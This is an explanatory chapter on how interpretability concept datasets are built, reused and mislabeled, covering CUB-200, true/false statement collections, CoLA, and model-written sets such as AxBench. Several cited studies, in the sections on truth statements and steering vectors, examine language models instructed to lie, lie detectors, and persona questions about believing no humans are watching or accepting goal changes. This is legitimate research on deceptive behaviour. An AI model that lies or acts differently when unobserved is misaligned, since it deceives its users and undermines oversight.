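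### Birds in 72 of 123 papers

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020. These were the ten most common:

| Dataset | What models predict | Examples | Concepts | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 72 |
| AwA2 | animal species | 37,322 | 85 | 22 |
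| CelebA | facial attributes | 202,599 | 40 | 21 |
| SkinCon | type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 15 |
| Derm7pt | melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | 10 |
| CheXpert | chest abnormalities | 224,316 | 14 | 7 |
| OAI | severity of osteoarthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 6 |
| PH2 | melanoma | 200 | 7 | 4 |
| CEBaB | restaurant ratings | 15,089 | 4 | 4 |
| DTD | material texture | 5,640 | 47 | 4 |

CUB-200, a collection of bird photos from 2011, appears in 59% of the papers. The last column adds up to 165 because some papers use several datasets. A different sample of papers would shift the numbers a little, but CUB-200 leads by 50 papers and would probably still rank first. The five medical datasets together account for 42 uses, far fewer than CUB-200, although medical diagnosis is a common argument for building these models.

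According to Skirzyński and colleagues, the makers of these datasets did not design them for concept supervision, which teaches a model to predict through concepts. The dates mostly support this, since eight of the ten datasets appeared before 2020, when a paper introduced concept bottleneck models under that name. AwA2, for example, accompanied a 2019 evaluation of zero-shot learning, in which a system must recognize categories it saw no pictures of in training. The description fits SkinCon and CEBaB less well, because both date from 2022 and their makers collected concept labels to analyze how models behave.

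Researchers who borrow labels do not know which concepts matter for the task, how many labels are wrong, or whether the list of concepts is complete. If a model does badly on CUB-200, the cause may be its design or something missing from the 312 concepts. Researchers who test only on CUB-200 cannot tell which, and this is one reason Skirzyński and colleagues built artificial datasets with known rules. They also judge that five of the ten datasets, including the top three, have no well-defined use. Some researchers use CelebA to predict how attractive a face is from attributes such as smiling, but it is hard to see who would need to correct "smiling" to get a better prediction.

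### One family of true and false statements

Reuse is harder to count in research on language models, because a dataset's name and contents can change from one paper to the next. The statements that researchers use to study truth are an example. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested whether a model's activations reveal that a statement is false. They needed clearly labeled statements on several unrelated topics so that they could train a classifier on some topics and test it on another. They could not find such a dataset, so they made one with 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts.

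For the first five topics, Azaria and Mitchell started from tables of properties. The row for hydrogen gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false statement, they took the value from another row at random, drawing again if the two values matched. This gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth topic, they asked ChatGPT for well-known scientific facts and then for the opposite of each. "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" became "The sky is often clear when it's going to rain". Two people checked these statements, and Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 that at least one checker questioned.

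Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found statements like these confusing and wrote simpler ones from fixed templates. In one set, "cities", each statement names the country a city is in. Azaria and Mitchell also had a "Cities" topic, but the new set comes from a different list and includes only places with more than 500,000 people. Marks and Tegmark used each country as often in false statements as in true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They also wrote statements that translate Spanish words into English and statements that compare numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

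Marks and Tegmark then varied the grammar by negating the city and Spanish statements with "not" and joining pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". If each half of an "and" statement is true half the time, the whole is true only a quarter of the time, and a classifier that labels everything false scores 75%. They therefore made each half true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that both halves are true half the time. For "or" statements, they balanced the labels by making each half *false* with probability 1/√2.

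They also kept Azaria and Mitchell's 1,200 statements about companies as a harder test. They took these from the repository of Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, two philosophers who had used the statements to criticize Azaria and Mitchell's classifier.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, combined the two collections. Their six topics came from these places:

| Topic | Statements | Taken from | Original source |
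|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 1,496 | Marks and Tegmark | Geonames, a database of places |
| Spanish translations | 354 | Marks and Tegmark | a list of common Spanish words |
| Symbols of elements | 186 | Azaria and Mitchell | PubChem's periodic table |
| Classes of animals | 164 | Azaria and Mitchell | National Geographic Kids |
| Home countries of inventors | 406 | Azaria and Mitchell | Wikipedia's list of inventors |
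| Scientific facts | 561 | Azaria and Mitchell | ChatGPT |

Of these 3,167 statements, 1,317 (42%) come from Azaria and Mitchell. Bürger and colleagues also used a negated version of every statement, which doubles the total to 6,334. Two of the six negated sets came from Marks and Tegmark and one from Levinstein and Herrmann, and Bürger and colleagues wrote the other three. They also made "and" and "or" versions for each topic, so the 24 datasets are six collections of facts, each in four grammatical forms.

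### Where the statements went next

One sentence in the collection is "The moon orbits around the Earth". It belongs to the scientific facts, so it presumably began as an answer from ChatGPT in early 2023. By 2025, researchers were using it and its neighbors for many purposes:

- Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, deleted half of a model's weights to make it smaller, and tested whether a probe could still separate true statements from false ones.
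- Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, shrank models in another way, by storing each weight with 2 or 4 bits instead of 16, and asked the models which statements were true.
- Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to lie about the statements and looked for changes in their activations.
- Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, wrote the statements into conversations in which an assistant tells the truth or a lie.

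Other researchers went back to the original collection. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes a replication on all six of Azaria and Mitchell's topics and adds new statements that language models generated from trivia questions. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, used the scientific facts to study lying in 15 models, after filtering the statements to make sure the models knew the answers. *Liars' Bench*, a benchmark for lie detectors, also contains statements from this family.

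The names make the family hard to recognize. The quantization paper includes the statements in its TruthfulnessEval framework, under the heading "Truthfulness on Logical Reasoning". Long and colleagues call nearly the same material "Curated Logical-Bench". Both papers disclose their source by crediting Bürger and colleagues, and Long and colleagues also credit the two earlier papers. But a reader who compares only the benchmark names would think the two papers used different data.

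Ichmoukhamedov and Martens turned 5,202 statements into 12 datasets containing over 62,000 conversations. They used three styles of conversation, each in four versions: unchanged, with more conversation after the lie, with a closing request to check for lies, or with both. The datasets are useful for studying how the *format* of a conversation affects a probe, which was the researchers' aim, but they contain only the original 5,202 true and false statements.

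### Why ten papers may not be ten tests

Suppose ten papers estimate how accurately a probe can detect truth, and each estimate contains two independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One comes from the statements, which may be unusually easy or contain an artifact. The other comes from something specific to the paper, such as a lucky choice of layer.

A single paper's estimate is then off by about √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points. If ten papers each use their own statements, averaging their results shrinks both errors, and the average is off by √(50/10) = 2.2 points. If all ten use the same statements, the first error is identical in every paper, so averaging reduces only the second, and the average is still off by √(25 + 25/10) = 5.2 points. In this example, averaging just two papers with separate statements gives a slightly smaller error of 5.0 points, and even a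 thousand papers using the same statements would not get below that.

The real proportions are unknown, and papers on related datasets usually share only some of their statements, but the problem is easy to find. The quantization paper reports that Llama-3.1-8B, before any compression, judged 97.17% of the plain affirmative statements correctly but only 55.91% of the "or" statements, where guessing gives about 50%. Long and colleagues tested the same model and got 97.33% and 53.05%. This looks like a successful replication of a surprising weakness. The model may be bad at reasoning with "or", or it may have trouble with stilted sentences, such as the ones in which Bürger and colleagues offer two countries for one city after the opening "It is the case either that". Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored around 90%, so larger models can handle the sentences, but a second test on the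 same material cannot show which explanation is right for the smaller model. The two results are even less independent because everyone who wrote the second paper, seven people in all, also co-wrote the first.

A shared source can also undermine a test that is supposed to use new data. Long and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and evaluated them on 14 "unseen" datasets, but 12 of these are "and" and "or" versions of the six topics used in training. Those 12 test whether a probe can handle new grammar, but they are a much weaker test of new subject matter, for which only the other two are suitable. Likewise, a probe trained on Azaria and Mitchell's full collection and tested on Marks and Tegmark's company statements would be tested on its own training data, though the different dataset names and authors would make this look like an out-of-distribution test.

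Whether reusing a dataset is a problem depends on the research question. Fu and colleagues wanted to know what pruning does to a model, so it made sense to give the pruned and unpruned versions the same statements. An artifact that helps a probe equally on both versions need not spoil the comparison. The artifact would be a problem for someone who cited the paper as further evidence that models represent truth. Ten papers that use the same statements on ten models can be a good test of whether a finding holds across models, but they may amount to little more than one test of whether the statements measure truth.

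### Software that carries datasets

Researchers increasingly get datasets from the software they use to train probes. *probelab*, a Python library, comes with several datasets on refusal and truth from earlier papers, including Marks and Tegmark's. Users have to supply their own examples for other concepts. The library also collects activations, trains a probe for each layer, and tests whether removing the probe's direction changes the model's behavior. A student could install it and find a "truth direction" in an afternoon without reading how the statements were chosen.

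Including datasets with software probably concentrates research on a few of them. A researcher with a new method needs a concept to demonstrate it on, and using the one that comes with the software takes no extra work. The next researcher wants results to compare with, so the same choice then looks standard. Truth and refusal can become the usual concepts without anyone deciding that they are the most important ones, or that these datasets contain the best examples of them.

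*lmprobe*, another Python library, also lets researchers share activations. One researcher runs a large model on a set of texts and uploads the activations to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Others can then download the activations from a single layer and train probes on them, which can make it possible to study a model with 70 billion parameters on a laptop instead of a server. The library stores each model's activations separately, so one set of texts can easily become several datasets, one for each model.

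Stored activations make it even easier to overlook where the texts came from and what they contain. The upload example for *lmprobe* includes the model name, the texts, optional labels and a free-text description, but no separate field for the texts' source or license. An uploader can put both in the description, but the upload works without them. A user who downloads the activations and labels can train an accurate probe without reading any of the texts, and so miss many artifacts, such as a telltale word or a difference in length, that are obvious to a reader but invisible in a list of 4,096 numbers.

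Software can spread good habits in the same way. *lmprobe* includes text-only baselines, such as classifiers that use only word counts or sentence length, and one command runs them all and ranks the results. Its documentation describes length as "surprisingly predictive for some tasks". Researchers didn't think of hypothesis-only classifiers for SNLI until three years after the dataset came out. A researcher who uses this library can run the equivalent check before writing the paper.

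### What a record of provenance should contain

Templates for such records have existed since 2018. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that year, are lists of questions about why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Data statements, from Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, are for language datasets and describe who wrote the texts, who labeled them, and which varieties of the language they represent. A useful record for a concept dataset would also include the written definition of the concept and the rule for making negative examples, since both affect what a probe learns.

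A dataset that borrows from others also needs entries for which version of each parent it used, which examples it left out or changed, what each parent's license allows, and where users can find corrections or a withdrawal notice. The family of datasets of true and false statements shows what happens when these entries are missing.

The early papers documented their datasets fairly well, and the lineage can be traced only because they did. Azaria and Mitchell name the source for each topic and explain how they made the false statements. Marks and Tegmark describe every dataset in an appendix and disclose that they got the company statements secondhand. Bürger and colleagues credit each borrowed dataset to the paper it came from.

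Version numbers are a weaker point. Azaria and Mitchell released their statements as a zip file on a personal website, under a name without a version or date. If they replaced the file, a paper that cites theirs would not show which one its authors had used. The numbers of statements already disagree in places:

- Marks and Tegmark list 31,960 statements in their version of CounterFact, a collection of factual claims by other researchers. Bürger and colleagues, who used that version, list 31,964.
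- Marks and Tegmark made 1,500 "and" statements about cities. Bürger and colleagues credit them with this set but give a size of 500 for each of their "and" sets.
- Bürger and colleagues' six topics contain 6,334 affirmative and negated statements. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, who describe their data as coming from all six topics in both forms, have 5,202.

Four extra statements out of nearly 32,000 will not change any conclusion, and the other differences may have harmless causes, such as random sampling or label balancing. But readers cannot tell from a shared citation whether two papers used the same data. Mirrors, which are copies of a dataset on different sites, create the same uncertainty. The company statements, for instance, have been available from Azaria and Mitchell, from Levinstein and Herrmann, and from Marks and Tegmark.

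Python packages are much easier to track. The public index that distributes both probe libraries gives every release a version number and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It also marks the current release of *lmprobe* as "With provenance", but that label refers to where the software package came from. The checksum can only confirm that a user has the same file as everyone else. Neither would show where the sentences in a dataset bundled with the package came from.

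Licenses are also easy to lose track of. Azaria and Mitchell list their sources in a footnote, but not the terms under which they used them. Before republishing Bürger and colleagues' six topics, a careful researcher would have to check the terms of Geonames, PubChem, National Geographic Kids, Wikipedia and ChatGPT, and identify which list of Spanish words they used. Simple facts such as the symbol for indium are unlikely to cause trouble, but some of the animal statements are closer to copied prose, such as one about "a long, tubular snout, large ears, and a powerful digging ability". The project page for *probelab* credits the papers behind its datasets but gives no license or version for them. An open license on a library's code does not settle whether others can reuse the datasets, because programmers cannot grant rights to texts that belong to someone else.

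Descriptions of a dataset can also change as papers reuse it. Marks and Tegmark adapted 4,450 statements from CommonClaim, a set of claims generated by GPT-3, to test whether a probe's direction carries over to messier text. They warned that the statements in their harder test sets were "sometimes ambiguous, malformed, controversial, or difficult to understand", and Bürger and colleagues repeated the warning about "some of these statements". The quantization paper applies the warning to the whole dataset, describing it as one of "4,450 ambiguous, malformed, or controversial statements", and presents it as a test of models' common sense.

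Papers can misreport the history of the research in the same way. Fu and colleagues credit Azaria and Mitchell with showing that classifiers need both affirmative and negated statements in their training data, but Marks and Tegmark ran that experiment. Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann criticized them because it therefore failed on negated ones. A reader who relied on Fu and colleagues' account would wrongly think that the original dataset included negated statements.

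Withdrawal is the hardest part of the record to maintain. If Azaria and Mitchell found that one of their scientific facts was wrong, they could correct their own file, but the sentence would remain in Bürger and colleagues' collection, in its negated and combined versions, in the conversations built from it, and in any library or activation dataset that includes them. A notice would help only if the owners of those copies saw it and could find the sentence, which is much easier if every example has kept a permanent number. Concept vectors are even harder to correct. A vector is an average over thousands of examples and doesn't show which ones went into it, so its users would need a saved list of those examples.

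## Errors found by inspecting the labels

Researchers have to inspect the examples to find out whether labels are right, because even a complete provenance record shows only where a label came from. Those who have done so have found three kinds of fault. Some labels are wrong. For example, linguists mark an unacceptable sentence with an asterisk, and if scanning software misses the asterisk, the sentence enters a dataset as acceptable. Other labels are contested, meaning that competent people disagree. "The men would have been all working" probably sounds fine to some English speakers and odd to others. Finally, some values, such as the leg color of a bird standing in tall grass, are missing because nobody could observe them.

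Wrong labels need correcting, contested labels need a record of how opinions split, and missing values should stay blank because a guess may add a new error. Skirzyński and colleagues checked the ten most common datasets in research on concept bottleneck models for similar faults and found subjective concepts in eight, noisy labels in six and missing values in five. Three datasets, including the bird collection CUB-200, have all three problems.

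### The grammar labels in CoLA

CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, contains 10,657 English sentences labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected the sentences from linguistics textbooks and papers and kept the original authors' judgments wherever possible. CoLA later became one of the nine tasks in GLUE and one of the 113 probing datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled.

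Kantamneni and colleagues found a problem with CoLA's labels while studying an SAE latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. When the latent activated on sentences labeled "acceptable", the sentences often did look ungrammatical. An ordinary probe found the same kind of sentence. They then asked three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) to judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences, and the majority answer differed from the label for about 25% of them.

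Warstadt and colleagues had run nearly the same check with people. Five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers, judged 200 sentences, and their majority contradicted 13% of the labels. Warstadt and colleagues attribute about 2 of those 13 points to scanning errors and the other 11 to missing context or dialect differences, so by their account most of the disagreement comes from contested labels rather than wrong ones. The margin of error for 200 sentences is about 5 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 13% and 25%.

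Kantamneni and colleagues call the 25% mislabeled "by this metric", but the models' vote can also be wrong. CoLA labels "I said that my father, he was tight as a hoot-owl", from a 1967 dissertation, as acceptable. People do talk like this, but a model trained mostly on edited prose may mark it unacceptable. Voting also helps less if the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 85% when they always err on the same sentences. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap a good deal. The students' answers are public, so someone could give the same 200 sentences to the three models and count how often they reject sentences the students accept.

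### What random errors do to a score

Suppose a probe is right with probability *a*, a label is wrong with probability *e*, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The probe's answer matches the label if both are right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*). It also matches if both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. That has probability (1 − *a*)*e*, so

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

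| True accuracy | Measured, 13% of labels wrong | Measured, 25% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 75% |
| 90% | 79.6% | 70% |
| 70% | 64.8% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect probe scores 75% and a probe that is truly 90% accurate scores 70%. The gap between them halves from 10 points to 5, and researchers would need more than four times as many test examples to detect it as reliably. AUROC falls in the same way if the classes are balanced and errors are equally common in both.

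If we know the fraction of wrong labels, *e*, we can calculate a probe's true accuracy *a* from its measured accuracy *m* as *a* = (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). A probe with a measured accuracy of 70% on CoLA would have a true accuracy of 90% using the error rate from one audit (a quarter of the labels), but only 77% using the rate from the other (13%).

The formula also applies to the audits, with the panel of judges in place of the probe. If a panel disagrees with 25% of the labels, it could be that the panel errs on 10% of sentences and 19% of the labels are wrong, or that the panel errs on 25% of sentences and every label is right.

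Random errors in the *training* labels can do less damage. In the toy example from the first section, the mean activation was (4, 1) for true sentences and (1, 0) for false ones. Flipping a quarter of the labels in each class at random would move these means, on average, to (3.25, 0.75) and (1.75, 0.25). The concept vector would become (1.5, 0.5), which is half as long as the original (3, 1) but points in the same direction. With a real, finite dataset, the direction would shift somewhat.

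Rare concepts are less protected from label errors. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped concept labels in CUB-200 and trained models on the result. With 40% of the labels flipped, average concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4%, while accuracy at naming the species fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. The loss in concept accuracy was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, whose combined accuracy dropped to 39.6% while the others stayed at 98.6%. These concepts were often the ones that mattered most for identifying a species.

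The rarity of some concepts may explain part of this. If 10% of images have a concept and 40% of all labels are flipped, only one in seven images labeled as having the concept actually has it. The audits all suggest error rates much lower than 40%, but species accuracy fell to 50.4% even at 20%.

### Errors that a probe can learn

The formula assumes that label errors are unpredictable. If the errors follow a pattern, a probe can learn the pattern and score higher by reproducing it. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a probe that reproduces every error scores 100% and a probe that classifies every example correctly scores 75%, so the test ranks the worse probe higher. Collecting more data with the same errors makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

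Systematic errors also change the concept vector's direction. Suppose again that the second number in the toy activations tracks final punctuation, and that annotators mistakenly label any false sentence ending in a period as true. The false sentence at (1, 1) is then labeled true, which changes the vector from (3, 1) to (2, 2). Punctuation now counts as much as the first number, yet the vector still ranks all four sentences perfectly when scored against the bad labels.

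Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten popular vision, language and audio test sets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they used an algorithm to flag examples where a trained model confidently predicted a different label, then showed each one to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples as errors, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of all the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, they found 2,916 errors in 50,000 images, or about 6%.

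These totals include contested labels as well as wrong ones. In IMDB, a collection of movie reviews labeled positive or negative, the workers rejected 725 labels, but a majority agreed on the opposite label for only 173 and they were split on the other 552. In ImageNet, only 1,428 of the 2,916 errors had one clear replacement. For another 597 images, a majority thought that both the original label and the algorithm's suggestion applied.

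Northcutt and colleagues then compared networks of different sizes on the errors that had a clear correction. Larger networks matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had apparently learned the patterns in the errors from training data with the same faults. This did not change the overall rankings on ImageNet, because most of its labels are right. Label errors are a greater concern for a concept dataset with an error rate closer to CoLA's.

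### Bird attributes assigned by species

Most research on concept bottleneck models uses a 2020 version of CUB-200 that contains a systematic error, which researchers introduced while trying to remove random errors. In the original dataset, one online worker labeled the 312 attributes for each photo and rated the certainty of each answer from 1 ("not visible") to 4 ("definitely"). The 2020 version keeps 112 attributes and assigns them by majority vote within each species, so every photo of a species has identical labels, even when the photos show different attributes.

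The majority vote for each species combined workers' answers about different birds, so it could overwrite correct answers as well as fix mistakes. If males of a species have a red crown but most of its photos show females, the vote removes the red crown from the males' labels. It can also label a bird as having black legs when its legs aren't visible in the photo. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species labels agreed with the original answers for only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Agreement was only 84% even among answers that workers had rated "definitely", so hesitant workers were not the main cause. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker had marked the attribute as present and the species label marked it as absent.

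A model that predicted exactly what the workers saw would therefore score about 82% on the species labels. The two standard models that Saralajew and colleagues tested scored about 95%. To score that high, a model has to recognize the species and predict its typical attributes, whether or not the photo shows them.

Saralajew and colleagues investigated this with a network that scores each attribute from a single small patch of the photo, so they could see which patch it used. After training on the species labels, the network used a patch in the right place for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, because it often scored body attributes from a patch on the head. Training on the workers' original answers lowered the head figure to 59% and raised the body figure to 46%. If a birdwatcher inspects the wing and corrects one of the model's wing attributes by hand, the model may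 use the new value as evidence about the head.

The original answers also have faults. Some workers marked body and tail attributes on photos that show only a head. Classifiers given only the workers' answers identified the species at most 37.5% of the time, while bottleneck models commonly exceed 70% from the photos. A user who discards the certainty ratings and keeps only the yes-or-no answers also can't tell a bird without black legs from a bird with hidden legs.

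### Faults that surfaced through odd scores

Researchers often inspect a dataset only after a result puzzles them. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a repackaged version of Broden that contains cropped images for 170 concepts. Their early results were inconsistent, and they suspected that SigLIP, their vision-language model, could not represent some of the concepts. They ranked the concepts by how well SigLIP separated positive from negative images and looked at the worst ones. The labels were wrong for 27 concepts (16%), including ordinary ones such as "clock", "mouth", "eye" and "cap".

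Tokas and colleagues named the 27 concepts and excluded them instead of repairing them. The errors may have entered when someone cropped Broden's images, so the finding doesn't show that the original dataset is equally bad. The count is probably incomplete even for the repackaged version. They inspected the concepts on which SigLIP did badly, which would miss any wrong labels that matched SigLIP's predictions. The images come with the code for a popular interpretability method, so earlier users may have computed a "clock" vector from them without looking at the images labeled "clock".

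Kantamneni and colleagues found a different fault in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a period and the human ones in a space, and the researchers trained their probes on the activation at that last token. One SAE entry distinguished the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. An ordinary probe pointed to the same flaw, since it was most active on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

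As with SNLI's artifacts, checking the labels one by one would not have revealed the problem, and annotators could hardly have seen a trailing space on a screen. Comparing the most common last characters in each class takes a few lines of code and would have exposed the problem before anyone trained a probe. Removing trailing spaces and final punctuation from all the texts would eliminate this clue, but not any deeper differences in formatting.

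### What quality control costs and misses

The obvious way to check labels is to have other people label the examples again, but this is expensive for datasets with many concepts. Relabeling every attribute in CUB-200 once would take about 3.7 million judgments. Dataset makers therefore tend to check only a sample, as Warstadt and colleagues did with 2% of CoLA. A sample can estimate the error rate, but checking it leaves nearly all the errors in place. More annotators also can't settle a belief-relative label such as "lie" without evidence of what the model believes.

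How dataset makers handle disagreements also matters. *JCoLA* (2023), which presents a Japanese counterpart to CoLA, reports that a majority of annotators agreed with 79.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 sentences. From a separate test set of 1,751 sentences, the makers deleted the 380 (22%) whose labels the majority had contradicted. The resulting 100% agreement is therefore not evidence of quality. The deleted sentences may have included both plain mistakes and subtle cases on which linguists and other speakers differ. The remaining sentences would test a probe on an easier and narrower concept of acceptability.

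An algorithm can reduce the work by choosing which examples people check. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had five workers judge each of 5,440 flagged images, which took 27,200 judgments instead of the 250,000 needed for the whole set. But the algorithm finds errors by comparing labels with a trained model's predictions, so it tends to miss errors that the model has learned. Checking a random sample of unflagged examples as well would show how many it misses. Northcutt and colleagues also found that some corrections were wrong even though all five workers had agreed on them.

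Deduplication, which means removing repeated examples, takes much less work. If the same sentence appears twice with opposite labels, at least one label is wrong or the question is contested, and a program can find such pairs in seconds. Deduplication also keeps copies of training examples out of the test set. But exact matching finds errors only in repeated examples, and looser matching can remove some of the most useful examples. CoLA labels "Betsy buttered the toast" acceptable and "Betsy buttered at the toast" unacceptable. A program that treats near-copies as duplicates might delete one of them, even though the pair is useful because it isolates a single point of grammar.

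Relabeling a few thousand examples with a model costs very little, and it works best for finding examples that deserve a second look. Using the model's labels as final can replace human errors with model errors, which are likely to be more consistent and so easier for a probe to learn. If researchers then use the dataset to study language models, the results may also be circular, since a probe might score well by finding what models tend to call ungrammatical. This risk is greater when a model writes both the texts and the labels.

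An experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues shows how badly automatic labels can work. They trained bottleneck models to classify cartoon robots by 12 body-part concepts whose true values they knew. With true training labels, correcting all the concepts by hand raised a standard model's accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%. When CLIP, another vision-language model, supplied the labels, the same corrections lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. Label errors explain only part of this drop. The second model also had a different design, and its accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers rounded its own concept scores to yes or no. The model had been using extra information in the exact scores, and its concepts no longer meant what their names suggested.

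Dataset makers can publish the individual judgments alongside the final label, whichever check they use. This takes almost no extra work once the judgments exist. Later users can then drop the contested examples, study them separately, or test whether a probe's predictions are also less confident on them.

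## Concept datasets written by language models

Language models can write labeled examples much faster and more cheaply than people can. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 144 training examples for one concept at about $0.008, so examples for 16,000 concepts cost around $130. By comparison, the image collection Broden has about 1,200 concepts.

The examples can also be labeled without annotators, because whoever writes the prompt decides whether the concept should appear. Such a label records what someone asked the model to write, which may differ from what it wrote. A model that writes thousands of examples repeats itself, as SNLI's paid workers did.

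### The letters A and B

Ethan Perez and colleagues released an early collection of this kind, the model-written evaluations, in 2022. A language model wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions for each of over 100 personas and behaviors, such as believing that no humans are watching. Researchers later used these questions to compute steering vectors.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested how well steering vectors work in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, using 40 datasets, nearly all from this collection. Each prompt contains a question and two answers marked (A) and (B), one of which shows the behavior. To compute a vector, they recorded the model's activation at the letter of each answer and averaged the difference over the training examples. If the behavior were always answer (A), the vector would represent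 the letter A, so they randomized the letters. They also randomized "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers.

They then added the vector to the model's activations at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its length. For each input, they measured how strongly the model preferred the letter of the answer that shows the behavior at each strength, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the input's "steerability". A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behavior it should produce.

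In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes, which can't be seen from the average alone. For example, if the slope is +2 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, the mean is +0.5, which looks like a modest success.

The letters explained part of the variation, even though they were balanced. Steering worked better when the intended answer was (A) on a dataset about a model's awareness of being a language model, and when it was (B) on one about accepting changes to its goals. "Yes" was generally easier to steer toward than "No". Randomizing the letters keeps them out of the average vector, but the model can still respond differently to that vector depending on which letter the answer has. The letters and the yes-or-no wording accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

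This problem comes at least partly from the multiple-choice format, and questions written by people might have it too. The experiment didn't include human-written versions of the same questions, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from having a model write them.

Tan and colleagues also found that datasets that were easy to steer with in one model tended to be easy to steer with in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But each behavior had only one dataset, so the correlation could also arise because some behaviors are harder to steer than others, however good the examples are. Separating the two explanations would require at least two independent datasets for the same behavior.

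Later work tried to predict which vectors will work. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that Braun and colleagues (2025) used the separation between positive and negative activations as a predictor, but that another group found it did not consistently match steering results. Gao and colleagues argue that some unpredictability is unavoidable. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. A vector averaged over many examples will deviate a little from the best direction for any one input, and that deviation may strengthen the target concept or a competing one. The size of the deviation can be estimated, but not which concept it will strengthen. If they are right, better examples would make steering more reliable only up to a point.

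### Building AxBench

Wu and colleagues wanted to compare many ways of detecting and steering concepts, because earlier steering benchmarks covered only a few methods on small tasks. They took their list of concepts from descriptions of SAE features. A feature is a direction an SAE learns, and it has no name until someone examines the texts that activate it. The website Neuronpedia publishes descriptions for the features of Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Language models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, wrote these descriptions.

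Some descriptions are clear, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". Others, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", are so vague that it is hard to imagine a text without the concept.

The examples for each description come from a four-step process:

1. **Genre.** GPT-4o mini decides whether the concept belongs to text, code or math. The program then draws instructions of that genre from existing collections. One asks why some people choose private schools, and another is a word problem about a piggy bank.
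2. **Positive examples.** GPT-4o mini responds to each instruction and works in the concept, even if the result is not fully coherent. The prompt tells it to avoid copying words from the description if it can.
3. **Negative examples.** The Gemma model that the researchers plan to steer responds to instructions from all three genres, without being told about any concept.
4. **Hard negatives, for testing only.** GPT-4o mini lists words related to the concept, finds an unrelated meaning for each, and writes responses that use the words in that sense. For "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts", a hard negative might mention the root of a tree.

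Wu and colleagues released the results in two main sizes:

| Dataset | Gemma 2 model | Concepts | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept500 | 2B, layers 10 and 20 | 500 per layer | 36,216 per layer | about 38,000 per layer |
| Concept500 | 9B, layers 20 and 31 | 500 per layer | 36,216 per layer | about 38,000 per layer |
| Concept16K | 2B, layer 20 | 15,582 | 1,122,048 | none |
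| Concept16K | 9B, layer 20 | 16,000 | 1,152,216 | none |

The third step lets a probe classify examples without detecting the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote all the positive training examples and a Gemma model wrote all the negative ones, so a probe can separate them by differences in the two models' writing. In the dataset of human and ChatGPT texts that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, the last character was enough to tell the two sources apart. A probe can also rely on genre. The instructions for the negatives are 70% text, 15% code and 15% math, so a probe for a programming concept can do well just by detecting code.

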